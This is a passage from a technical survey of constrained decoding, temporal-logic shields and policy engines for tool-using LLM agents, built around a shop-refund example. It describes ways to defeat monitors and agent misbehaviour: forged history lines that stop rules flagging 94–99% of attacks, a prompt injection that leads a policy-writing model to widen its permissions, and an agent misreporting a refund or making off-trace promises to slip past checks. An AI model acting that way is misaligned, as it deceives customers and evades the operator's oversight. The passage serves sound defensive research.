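The denominator is the same for every valid output in the first formula but depends on the path in the second, so masking can change which valid output is most likely.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distortion with strings of five bits. The grammar accepts 17 strings, the 16 that start with 1 plus 00000. If the model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, all 32 possible strings are equally likely, so 00000 should make up 1/17 of the valid output. With masking, both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first bit, and the model picks 0 half the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

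The missing ingredient is the future. Let *h* be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from a given text, ends with a valid output. Alpay and Senturk show that the correct probability of a next token *v* is

$$p(v \mid x_{<i}, L) = p(v \mid x_{<i})\,\frac{h(x_{<i}v)}{h(x_{<i})}$$

Masking ignores *h*, so it gives the right probabilities at a step only if *h* is the same for every allowed token. In the example, *h* is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1.

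*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li et al., 2025) reports a case from real code in which masking leads a model to the wrong function. A programmer using version 2 of the PyTorch library wants the rank of a matrix. Without masking, the model gives a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else. Masking raises the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%, when it should favour the replacement. This happens because the mask allows `matrix` as a first token, since `matrix_power` exists, and the model picks it 60.46% of the time. The mask then removes `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point, and the model usually writes `power` instead.

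The same thing could happen with tools. Suppose a shop withdraws the function `cancel_return` but keeps `cancel_account`. An agent trying to cancel a return can write `cancel_`, after which the mask allows only `account`. The agent then cancels the customer's account, even though the mask has enforced the list of permitted functions exactly.

Both formulas give every valid output at least its original probability, and they differ only in how they distribute the probability that invalid outputs had. If the unconstrained model already writes valid output 99% of the time, and masked generation always finishes, the two methods can differ by at most one percentage point on any outcome. The distortion is therefore negligible for a capable model filling in a familiar form. It becomes serious when the grammar forbids what the model was most likely to write, as it often does when a developer uses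 a grammar to enforce a rule. Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for some combinations of model and constraint, showing that the divergence can grow without limit as the valid share of probability approaches zero. They call the bias universal, but their theorem shows only that bad cases exist.

### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and try again. This gives exactly the right distribution, but a model that writes one valid output in a thousand will need about a thousand attempts.

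Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. When their algorithm, ASAp, produces an invalid output, it subtracts that output's probability from every step that led there, then samples again. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trade-off between distortion and computation with a 7-billion-parameter model asked to summarize the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. Masking produced text full of mangled words, such as "computionl modeles". ASAp, with a limit of 2,000 model calls, produced only the title "History of Intelligence". The paper's own method, which steps back part of the way after each error instead of starting over, produced a readable paragraph. It is faster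 than ASAp on hard constraints but doesn't remove the distortion completely.

*AdapTrack* also backtracks. When the mask removes a large share of the probability, the algorithm recalculates how likely the earlier tokens should have been. In the PyTorch example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the algorithm keeps that token less than 1% of the time and otherwise goes back to choose another. Yongmin Li and colleagues tested this on 419 TensorFlow functions whose names got longer in a new version. The mask enforced the new version's names. One 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote the right function 7.2% of the time without a mask, 18.4% with masking alone and 54.9% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 files of real code from GitHub, the same model scored 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%. The gain over masking was much smaller in general programming, with the score on the HumanEval benchmark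 rising from 64.2% to 69.2%. In the renamed-function test, AdapTrack needed about 60% more model calls than masking.

Özgü and colleagues avoid resampling with SHIM, a small model that estimates *h* from the candidate token and the parser state, which the decoding engine already tracks. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs, labelled each one valid or invalid, and fitted SHIM to the results, which took at most five minutes. On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, SHIM's KL divergence from the correct distribution, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was on average four to five times lower than masking's. The simpler version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. A test on database queries had only four cases, and plain masking did best on one of them.

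Developers can also train the main model to work under the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. Its 1-billion-parameter model scored about 0.55 on the Gloss task, compared with 0.34 for ordinary greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely allowed token. The model also outscored sampling methods that generate ten times as many outputs.

All the sampling corrections aim to preserve the relative probabilities that the model assigns to valid outputs. If a thief's story has made the thief's card the most probable choice, even a perfect correction will keep it the most probable choice.

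### Does structured output make models less accurate?

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. Researchers have argued since then about whether the mask or the request for a format causes the decline, and in 2026 several groups tried to separate the two effects.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. They compared free answers with answers to a prompt that requested a format, and then added masking to the same prompt. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, ran the same kind of comparison on six models with a set of 500 mathematics problems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) did so for three models. Their results disagree sharply:

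| Source | Models | Effect of requesting the format | Further effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | six open models, up to 32 billion parameters | −3.9 points on average | −1.6 points on average |
| Reddy and colleagues | six open models, 1 to 14 billion parameters | −0.2 to −5.2 points | −9.4 to −27.6 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B | −5.7 to +3.4 points | −1.2, −4.4 and −25.3 points |

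Lee and colleagues blame the prompt, while Reddy and colleagues blame the mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that many comparisons of constrained and unconstrained models are unfair because the models have different prompts or have to produce different outputs. They prove that if the reasoning before the answer is the same and the grammar permits the correct answer, masking cannot make that answer less likely, because renormalizing divides its probability by a number no greater than 1. (The five-bit example is consistent with this. None of the 17 valid strings becomes less likely, though only 00000 becomes more likely.) In one of their experiments, a model reasoned freely and a second model then extracted the answer. Adding a mask to the extraction step raised accuracy for all six models they report, by about three to six points.

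The proof doesn't cover a mask that applies to the reasoning itself, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect is then unpredictable. Such a mask probably explains much of the large loss that Reddy and colleagues found. The schema in their worked example has only one field, for the final answer, so a masked model has to answer immediately, while an unmasked model can work through the problem first. Measurement errors can also look like a loss caused by masking. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traced an implausible early accuracy of 27.2% for Qwen3-8B to the software cutting off the model's reasoning.

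Reddy and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the structured answer under the mask with the draft in its input. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask removes less probability. Averaged over six models and four sets of problems, accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. On grade-school mathematics, it rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass. Both methods require the model to generate more text, but an agent that reasons in free text before each tool call already does something similar, provided the mask starts only when the call does.

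The losses may also be disappearing in stronger models. Without masking, three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested did at least about as well with a required format as without one. But masking with an XML grammar lowered the mathematics score of one of these three, GPT-5.4-nano, by 59.4 points, while masking with a JSON grammar raised it slightly. Most of the other evidence comes from small open models, so it is a weak guide to how much the best models of late 2026 lose.

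### Field names as instructions

A schema's wording also affects the model. The mask forces the model to write each field's name before its value, and the name becomes part of the text the model continues from. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested this on seven models by changing one field's name from the neutral `steps` to a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show its reasoning. The output structure and decoding engine stayed the same.

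On grade-school mathematics, the change in the enforced schema raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. When Le also put the same sentence in the prompt, the Llama model's score rose to 68.5%. On a harder set of problems, most effects were too small to distinguish from chance, but there were a few exceptions, including one reasoning model that fell from 41.8% to 24.0%.

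A shop could try this with R2 by renaming `payment_method_id` to `original_payment_method_or_existing_gift_card_id`. The mask would guarantee that every finished call contains the new name. The model's choice of the right card would remain as uncertain as with any other rule stated in a prompt. Le's results suggest testing the new name on the particular model before relying on it.

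## Temporal-logic shields: how they are built and what they prove

A grammar constrains only the text of the current call. R1 (confirm the customer's identity before opening an order) and R4 (do not end the session while a promised refund is unpaid) depend on other calls in the same session. To enforce them, a developer needs a formal language for rules about order, usually temporal logic, and a program that tracks the session's state. The program can be an ordinary monitor or a shield, which engineers compute in advance from a temporal-logic specification. A shield also blocks a step that breaks no rule if compliance could no longer be guaranteed afterwards.

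### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "this call opens an order". Temporal operators then relate one step to the others. R1 and R4 need three of them:

- **G** φ ("always φ") is true at a step if φ is true there and at every later step.
- **F** φ ("eventually φ") is true at a step if φ is true there or at some later step.
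- φ **W** ψ ("φ weak until ψ") is true if φ holds at every step before the first ψ, or at every remaining step if ψ never comes.

Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for programs that run forever. Agent sessions end, so agent monitors mostly use a later version for finite traces. In that version, the two rules are:

$$\text{R1:}\;\; \neg\mathit{open}\;\mathbf{W}\;\mathit{confirm} \qquad\qquad \text{R4:}\;\; \mathbf{G}(\mathit{promise} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{pay})$$

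R1 uses the weak until because an ordinary until would require an identity check in every session, even when the customer only asks about opening hours. A monitor of tool calls can't check R4 directly, because agents make promises in chat messages, which the monitor never receives. So suppose the shop requires its agent to register each promise with a call named `promise_refund`.

Any formula of this kind compiles to a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. For an unfinished trace, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four verdicts. A formula is permanently satisfied if every continuation satisfies it and permanently violated if none does. Otherwise it is currently satisfied or currently violated, depending on what the answer would be if the session stopped at that moment. Here is a session of four calls:

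| Call | R1 | R4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `find_user_id_by_email`, successful | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 2. `get_order_details` | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 3. `promise_refund` | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| 4. `return_delivered_order_items` | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

If the agent had tried to open the order first, the call would have permanently violated R1, and the monitor would have blocked it. As written, R4 is a liveness property, so a monitor that blocks only permanent violations does not act on it until the agent tries to end the session, when the trace is complete and the current verdict becomes final.

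ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' monitor, rewrites the formula after each call into whatever the rest of the session still has to satisfy, instead of constructing the whole automaton. It blocks a call that would reduce the formula to "false". The work per call doesn't grow with the length of the trace, but the method can detect a violation late. For example, no session can satisfy "eventually pay, and never pay", yet the rewriting doesn't reduce this to "false" until the agent tries to pay.

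### From monitor to shield

Two sensible rules can create that impossible combination. Suppose a shop adds a rule that the agent must not issue refunds after handing the customer over to a human colleague. The agent promises a refund and then proposes the handover. This breaks neither rule, since R4 is only currently violated. After the handover, however, paying the refund would break the new rule, and leaving it unpaid would break R4.

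ContrAgent checks each contract (a rule with its assumptions) separately, so it would allow the handover. It also tests a set of contracts for conflicts beforehand, but these two would pass because a session without promises satisfies both. A shield checks the rules together and blocks the handover until the agent has paid.

*Shield Synthesis* (2015) developed this idea for reactive systems, programs that respond continually to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and will try dangerous actions unless something stops it.

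One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. No rule explicitly forbids opening the valve at 95 litres, but three seconds at full inflow could add 6 litres, leaving the controller to either let the tank overflow or close the valve too soon. The shield therefore blocks the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

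Alshiekh and colleagues compute such limits by solving a game between the controller and its environment. Each state of the game combines the state of the specification's automaton with the state of an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. In each round, the environment picks an observation *l*, such as the water level, and the controller picks an action *a*. The controller wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. To find the winning region *W*, an algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes those from which the environment can force the game out of the set. If δ gives the next state, the shield in state *g* allows these actions:

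$$\{\,a \mid \delta(g,l,a)\in W\,\}$$

The tank's game has 602 states, and the controller can win from most of them.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never violates the specification and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking it could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. Both results depend on the abstraction. If the inlet delivers 3 litres per second, which the abstraction rules out, the controller wins the game even though the real tank floods.

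Customers and payment services are much harder to model than water tanks. If the payment service might decline every attempt, no agent can guarantee R4 after making a promise, so a strict shield would forbid all promises. Computing a shield can also take a long time. According to *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), checking a history takes time proportional to its length once the automaton exists. But finding a winning strategy for an LTL specification is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the specification's length. This computation happens before the agent runs.

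### Agent-C: a solver query for every call

In December 2025, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, presented Agent-C, which avoids solving a game in advance by querying a solver about each call as it comes up. They tested it on τ-bench, so their specifications include versions of R1 and R2. In their language, slightly simplified, R1 is:

```
Before( get_order_details(order_id = o),  True,
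        find_user_id_by_email(email = e),
        output == owner(o) )
```

Any call that opens order `o` must come after an email lookup that returned the order's owner. The `True` means the rule covers every such call. The language also has `After` for duties, `Seq` for required sequences, and the quantifiers `Forall` and `Exists`.

Agent-C keeps a trace of every call with its arguments, its result and any relevant facts about the tools' state just before the call. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C does the following:

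1. It looks up the facts the rules mention, such as who owns the order, through read-only functions supplied by the tools' developers.
2. It appends the proposed call to the trace.
3. It translates the extended trace and the specification into a single formula of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists".
4. It runs the solver Z3 to find out whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true.

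In the translation, R1 becomes a statement about times *t*:

$$\forall t:\; \mathrm{call}_t=\mathit{open} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t'<t:\; \mathrm{call}_{t'}=\mathit{lookup} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{output}_{t'}=\mathrm{owner}(o_t)$$

The calls already in the trace have fixed values, while future calls are unknowns that the solver can set freely. So "satisfiable" means that the session can still finish in a way that obeys every rule. If the agent's first call opens an order, no future call can supply the lookup that should have come before it, and the formula is unsatisfiable. A promised refund leaves the formula satisfiable because the solver can add a later payment. The handover in the earlier example would make it unsatisfiable, so Agent-C would block that step, as a shield does.

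This test is more lenient than Alshiekh and colleagues' game, though. It requires only that some continuation complies, assuming the tools return whatever results it needs, while the game requires the controller to succeed against every response the abstraction allows. So Agent-C would permit a promise even if the payment service was likely to decline.

Agent-C discards a call unless the solver returns "satisfiable", so when the solver can't resolve a difficult formula, the result is over-blocking rather than a violation. With an open-weight model, Agent-C uses constrained decoding to generate the function name and then the arguments. It can backtrack to the function name and sample again, with a penalty against repeating the same violation. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C resends the whole prompt and samples another call, which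 uses more tokens.

When the retries run out, Agent-C replaces the forbidden call with a call to `emit_error`, a tool that only adds an error message to the model's input. The session then continues, so an agent that keeps proposing the same forbidden call could repeat this cycle many times without breaking a rule or helping the customer.

The end of a session works differently. If the model produces plain text instead of a tool call, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace may stop there. If it may, Agent-C delivers the text and records a safe ending. If a promised refund is still unpaid, it records an error ending and delivers no text. It neither pays the refund nor gives the model another chance to do so. (This formal model fits a chat awkwardly, since it treats any plain text as the end of the session, and a refund agent normally writes to the customer several times.)

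The language also doesn't let an `After` rule refer to the result of a later call, because that result doesn't exist when Agent-C checks the rule. R4 can therefore require a later call to the refund function but not a successful one, so the duty to refund counts as done even if the payment fails.

### MENTOR: a game with advice

*Mentor* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) presents MENTOR, which returns to games and adds guidance. An agent that learns only that its call was blocked often proposes the same call again, so MENTOR also suggests what to do instead.

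Their main example is a manual for business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking anything, must not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason.

Before any task begins, language models translate the manual into LTL formulas for the order of calls and separate constraints on their arguments. (A later section covers how reliably they do this.) A program then compiles the LTL formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. Each state of the game records what the rest of the session must still satisfy. Calling `done` ends the session, but wins the game only if no obligation is outstanding.

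An algorithm computes a strategy template from this game. The template marks certain calls as unsafe or progressing. An unsafe call breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and a progressing call helps to fulfil an open duty. The agent may choose any call that isn't unsafe, whether or not it makes progress.

At the start of the Toronto trip, both booking functions and `done` are unsafe, and `check_distance` is progressing. After `check_distance` returns 700 km, booking a flight is progressing, but `done` is still unsafe. The agent then tries to book business class. The template allows a flight, but the argument constraint rejects the class, so the solver searches for permitted arguments and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. `done` becomes safe only after a confirmed booking.

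Strictly speaking, no agent could win this game if the environment refused every booking. Anand and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a call is safe if at least one compliant complete trace is still possible after it. Agent-C's solver checks essentially the same condition. But MENTOR's duties can require a confirmed result, so a failed booking leaves the duty open. A version of R4 written for MENTOR could require that the payment succeed.

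MENTOR can deliver its verdicts to the agent as text or at the token level. The text form blocks an unsafe call and returns the relevant sentence of the manual with a suggested call. If the call is allowed but a duty is still unmet, it adds a reminder to the result. The token form also masks the tokens of unsafe calls, as in constrained decoding, and raises the probability of calls that make progress a little more each time the agent passes them over. Because masking restricts each argument separately, it can still allow a forbidden combination of arguments, so MENTOR checks the finished call again.

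Two features weaken the guarantee. First, MENTOR relies on a labeler, a language model that converts the user's request and any free-text results into structured facts, such as `urgent=false` or "at least 500 km". The program that issues verdicts is deterministic, but if the labeler misreads a distance, the program will apply the rules to the wrong value. Second, MENTOR refuses `done` only up to a limit. In one set of experiments, agents could make 40 calls, and after 25 the shield let them finish with duties still open. This prevents endless sessions, but a refund agent could keep making calls until it is allowed to finish.

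*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does more of the checking before the first call. The agent writes a plan in a small programming language, and the verifier Dafny checks that every path through it respects the tools' requirements, obeys the policy and never gets stuck. In one example, Dafny rejects a plan to cancel an airline reservation because the plan omits a required check that none of the flights has been flown. If the agent can't produce a fully verified plan within its retry limit, it proceeds with the best one it has. A monitor still checks every actual call, and when it blocks one, the agent can use the plan to see what remains to be done.

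Some systems that write their rules in temporal logic don't enforce them strictly. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) gives each rule a learned weight and allows an action if a calculated probability exceeds a threshold, so other rules can outweigh the one an action breaks. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a language model writes LTL rules for agents that do simulated household tasks or play Minecraft, and the system removes a rule that blocks the agent too often. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests a mode that blocks a forbidden call once but allows it if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. That may be reasonable for a rule meant to save time, but it would be a poor way to enforce R2.

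### Rules about particular orders, payees and times

Both formulas at the start of this section have a flaw that doesn't show up in the four-call session, which involves only one customer and one order. LTL is propositional, so *promise* and *pay* are true or false at each step and carry no order number. If the agent promises refunds on two orders and then pays only one, R4 still counts as satisfied because a payment follows each promise.

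Defining a separate proposition for each order soon becomes impractical. An automaton that tracks which of *k* customers have passed the identity check needs a state for every possible subset, or 2<sup>*k*</sup> states, which is more than a million for 20 customers. A developer also can't list orders that customers haven't placed yet. Ignoring the arguments would be worse. Anand and colleagues point out that one short trip in the travel example would then prohibit flights on every route.

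First-order temporal logic solves this by adding variables and quantifiers:

$$\forall o:\;\; \mathbf{G}\big(\mathit{promise}(o) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{pay}(o)\big)$$

A monitor only needs to consider the orders that come up. Elkoussy and Perez extract the values from the trace and substitute each one into the formula, so three promised refunds produce three separate checks. MENTOR also tracks each route separately. The rules in He et al. quantify over calls and can also require data to flow from one call to another. One rule requires the amount of an airline refund to depend on the result of an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which would catch an amount that the model made up. ContrAgent handles counts and totals with numeric counters outside the automaton, so the automaton stays finite.

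Metric temporal logic adds time limits. It can close the loophole in R2 that lets a thief add a gift card just before asking for a refund. Let **O** mean "at some step up to now", with a subscript giving how long ago that step must have been. The shop could then require any gift card that receives a refund to have been on the account for at least a day:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall c:\;\; \mathit{refund\_to\_gift\_card}(c) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{[24\,\mathrm{h},\,\infty)}\;\mathit{added}(c)$$

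In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) evaluate rules of this kind with MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. Under a rule that consent to a data export lasts 24 hours, MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. They had to write the test logs themselves because none of the three agent-security benchmarks they examined records when events happened. The test therefore shows that the logic can express such rules, but provides little evidence of how they would work in a real deployment.

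Some rules limit how often something happens within a moving window of time, such as the share of this week's refunds that went to gift cards. Checking these rules requires arithmetic over many events. *SoK* (2026) points out that ordinary temporal logic has no such arithmetic, and suggests a metric first-order logic that can aggregate numbers, or a language designed for numeric streams.

### What the proofs cover

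Kamath and colleagues prove two theorems about Agent-C. First, if a trace is compliant, it remains compliant after Agent-C releases a tool call. Here, "compliant" means only that a compliant ending is still possible. Second, every session with a safe ending satisfies the specification. This theorem doesn't cover sessions that end in an error, so it can hold even if a customer's refund never arrives.

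Like the earlier results on monitors, both theorems hold whatever the model proposes, provided that the facts Agent-C reads are true and no other process changes the tools' state. The second condition can fail in a real shop, where a clerk might edit the order between the check and the refund.

The theorems also prove compliance only with the formulas, which may differ from the rules they formalize. The retail policy allows refunds to an *existing* gift card, but Kamath and colleagues' formula for R2 accepts any payment ID that contains the text `gift_card`. This does little harm on τ-bench, because the refund tool rejects payment IDs that aren't in the customer's profile. If a shop's tool lacked that check, an agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card and still provably comply with the formula.

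Attackers can also target the history that a monitor relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags bank transfers to payees who have never appeared in the account data, and a similar rule for email recipients. They then added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account or address in the format of a genuine record. The rules stopped flagging 94% of 403 banking runs and 99% of 203 email runs. The team then changed the rules to accept a name only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. After this change, the added line no longer prevented any flags, and the rules still caught as many of the original attacks. An attacker who can corrupt the database behind the lookup would still succeed.

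Contracts make some of these conditions explicit. In ContrAgent, each rule has an assumption about the environment, such as "the policy service supplies valid authorization data", and a guarantee about the agent that applies only if the assumption holds. When something goes wrong, the operator can see which of the two failed. But the monitor can detect a broken assumption only if the events it receives show signs of it, so it would miss false authorization data in the correct format.

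These guarantees don't cover what the agent tells the customer. Agent-C checks whether a session may end but not whether the closing message is true. Anand and colleagues state that MENTOR can't ensure that an agent's text is correct and isn't suitable for settings that require interaction with people, which would rule out the refund agent. ContrAgent can match patterns in the model's output, but this has the same weakness as any list of banned phrases. So an agent could obey R1, R2 and R4 in every call and still tell a customer that $400 is on its way after refunding $40. It could also promise a refund in the chat without calling `promise_refund`. The trace would then contain no promise, so R4 would be satisfied.

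## Policy engines on tool calls: permissions, data labels and provenance

R2 (refund only to the original payment method or a gift card already on the account) doesn't depend on the sequence of calls, so a policy engine can enforce it. The simplest engines for agents check each tool call on its own. More complex ones also track where the data in a call came from, which is necessary to enforce R3 (never send customer data to an outside address).

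### Rules on a single call

In AgentSpec, a small rule language for agents, each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce it with a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, so the payment should go through, but the agent might later confuse him with another Bob. Their rule triggers on any transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. R2 would look like this:

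```
rule @refund_destination
trigger
    return_delivered_order_items
check
    !is_original_payment_method
    !is_gift_card_on_account
enforce
    stop
end
```

The `!` means "not", and the rule fires only if every line under `check` is true. The checks are Python functions that receive the user's request and the trace so far, and they can look up the order in the shop's database. Before the agent runs, a developer writes them by hand or has a language model write them.

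The response `stop` ends the task. A rule can also run a preset action, request the user's approval, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it choose another action. Requesting the user's approval makes sense in the Bob example because the money is the user's own. In a shop, the user is the customer, and a thief would approve a refund to their own card, so an employee has to give the approval instead.

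AgentSpec allows any call that triggers no rule. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed around the principle of least privilege, does the opposite. Each of its rules allows or forbids one tool under conditions on the arguments. Progent tries the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither. The conditions can compare an argument with constants, lists and text patterns, but they can't look anything up. For R2, something has to write the permitted payment IDs into the policy once the agent has opened the order. In simplified notation:

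```
allow return_delivered_order_items
  when order_id == "#W2890441"
   and payment_method_id in ["credit_card_1061405", "gift_card_5560012"]
```

Progent uses a language model for this. The model writes an initial policy from the user's request and proposes updates as tool results come in. Since a prompt injection in a tool result could influence those updates, a solver compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the update automatically only when

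$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver tests this by searching, tool by tool, for arguments that *P′* would allow and *P* would block. If it finds any, the update needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Their main example shows how much then depends on the approver. A user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list contained in an email, so the initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the agent needs new permissions for both. One of the other emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model follows that instruction, it proposes a permission to send email. The solver correctly reports that both updates add permissions, but it cannot determine which one serves the user.

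*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial tool results may lead Progent to relax its own policy. With the solver check, an approver decides whether to allow such a change. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for each tool, or a setting that always agrees. Shi and colleagues used the always-agree setting in their main experiments to simulate a careless user, so those results measure how well a model writes policies and provide little evidence about monotonic confinement.

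Cedar is a general authorization language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a principal (whoever is asking) on a resource, and Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe how an application supplies the facts with every request. R2 could be written as:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"refunds",
    action == Action::"RefundOrder",
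    resource
)
when {
    resource is Order &&
    (context.destination == resource.paidWith ||
     resource.customer.giftCards.contains(context.destination))
};
```

Here the shop's software looks up the order, passes it to Cedar as the `resource`, and puts the proposed destination in the `context`. Cedar then compares the two. Because the software supplies the data, it can easily close the gift-card loophole, at least within a session, by filling `giftCards` from a copy of the account made before the session began. But Cedar can't enforce R1 (confirm the customer's identity before opening an order) by itself, because it keeps no record of earlier requests. The shop's software would have to keep a list of confirmed customers and send it with every request.

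These limits make Cedar unusually easy to analyze. It has no general loops, so every evaluation ends, and the verdict doesn't depend on the order of the policies. A solver can also compare two versions of a policy set exactly. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do application that forbids interns to create lists. When a developer merges this rule into another one, the solver finds that only the old version allows an intern's request to see the lists they own. Before changing its refund policy, a shop could use the same comparison to check whether the new version allows any refund that the old one blocked.

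### Labels for secrecy and integrity

None of these rules can enforce R3 precisely. The engine receives an email's recipient and text, but it would have to recognize customer data in any wording, including a summary or translation. Information-flow control avoids this problem by labelling data when it enters the system and carrying the labels along with it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives every piece of data an integrity label and a secrecy label. The integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. The secrecy label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can list the people who may read the data. When data is combined, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. For example, if Alice and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only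 Bob may read a summary of both. The model's context takes the combined label of everything in it.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* summarizes the FIDES policy as two rules: the agent may not make a consequential call while its context contains untrusted content, and it may not disclose confidential data to a destination that isn't cleared for it. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a blender if the supplier has recalled it. Once the agent loads the supplier's page to check, its context contains untrusted content and it can no longer issue the refund, even if the page is harmless and the customer is entitled to the money.

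To reduce this loss, FIDES can keep the page out of the context. It stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool, for instance to save the page with the order. FIDES does this only for data that would change the context's label. If the agent needs information from the page, FIDES gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format enforced by constrained decoding. For the recall page, the answer might be limited to yes or no, and the developer might decide to trust such a narrow answer. Planted text could still cause a wrong "yes", but it couldn't insert an attacker's card number.

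Costa and colleagues describe how hiding data from an agent limits the tasks it can complete. A task is data independent if the same tool calls and final response solve it whatever the data contains. "Save this letter with the order" is close to data independent, since the agent can pass the letter along unread. "Do what the letter asks" is not, because the right calls depend on what the letter says. An agent that can only pass variables can complete only data-independent tasks. With the quarantined model it can complete more, as long as the developer has foreseen which facts it will need.

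They characterize what this kind of tracking can enforce as a combination of safety properties and explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference because it covers secret data that flows into an action, but not everything an outsider could infer from whether the action happened.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from a team that includes two of AgentDojo's authors, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A separate model without tools reads the untrusted data and returns values for the program's variables. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes this as separating control flow from data flow. Text planted in the data can't add steps to the program, and it can affect which steps run only through a choice the planner wrote into the program. It can still supply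 a bad value, such as the wrong address, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it before a tool uses it. This design is less flexible because the planner can't write a program for a request that appears only in untrusted data, such as a customer's letter.

Costa et al. and Shi et al. both assume that the user is honest and that attacks arrive through tool results. A shop can't assume this, because its users are customers and a few of them are dishonest. If it labelled every customer message as untrusted, the FIDES policy would block every refund. Labels can protect an honest customer from text planted in a web page, but the shop still needs R2's lookup to guard against dishonest customers.

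### FORGE: following influence through a graph

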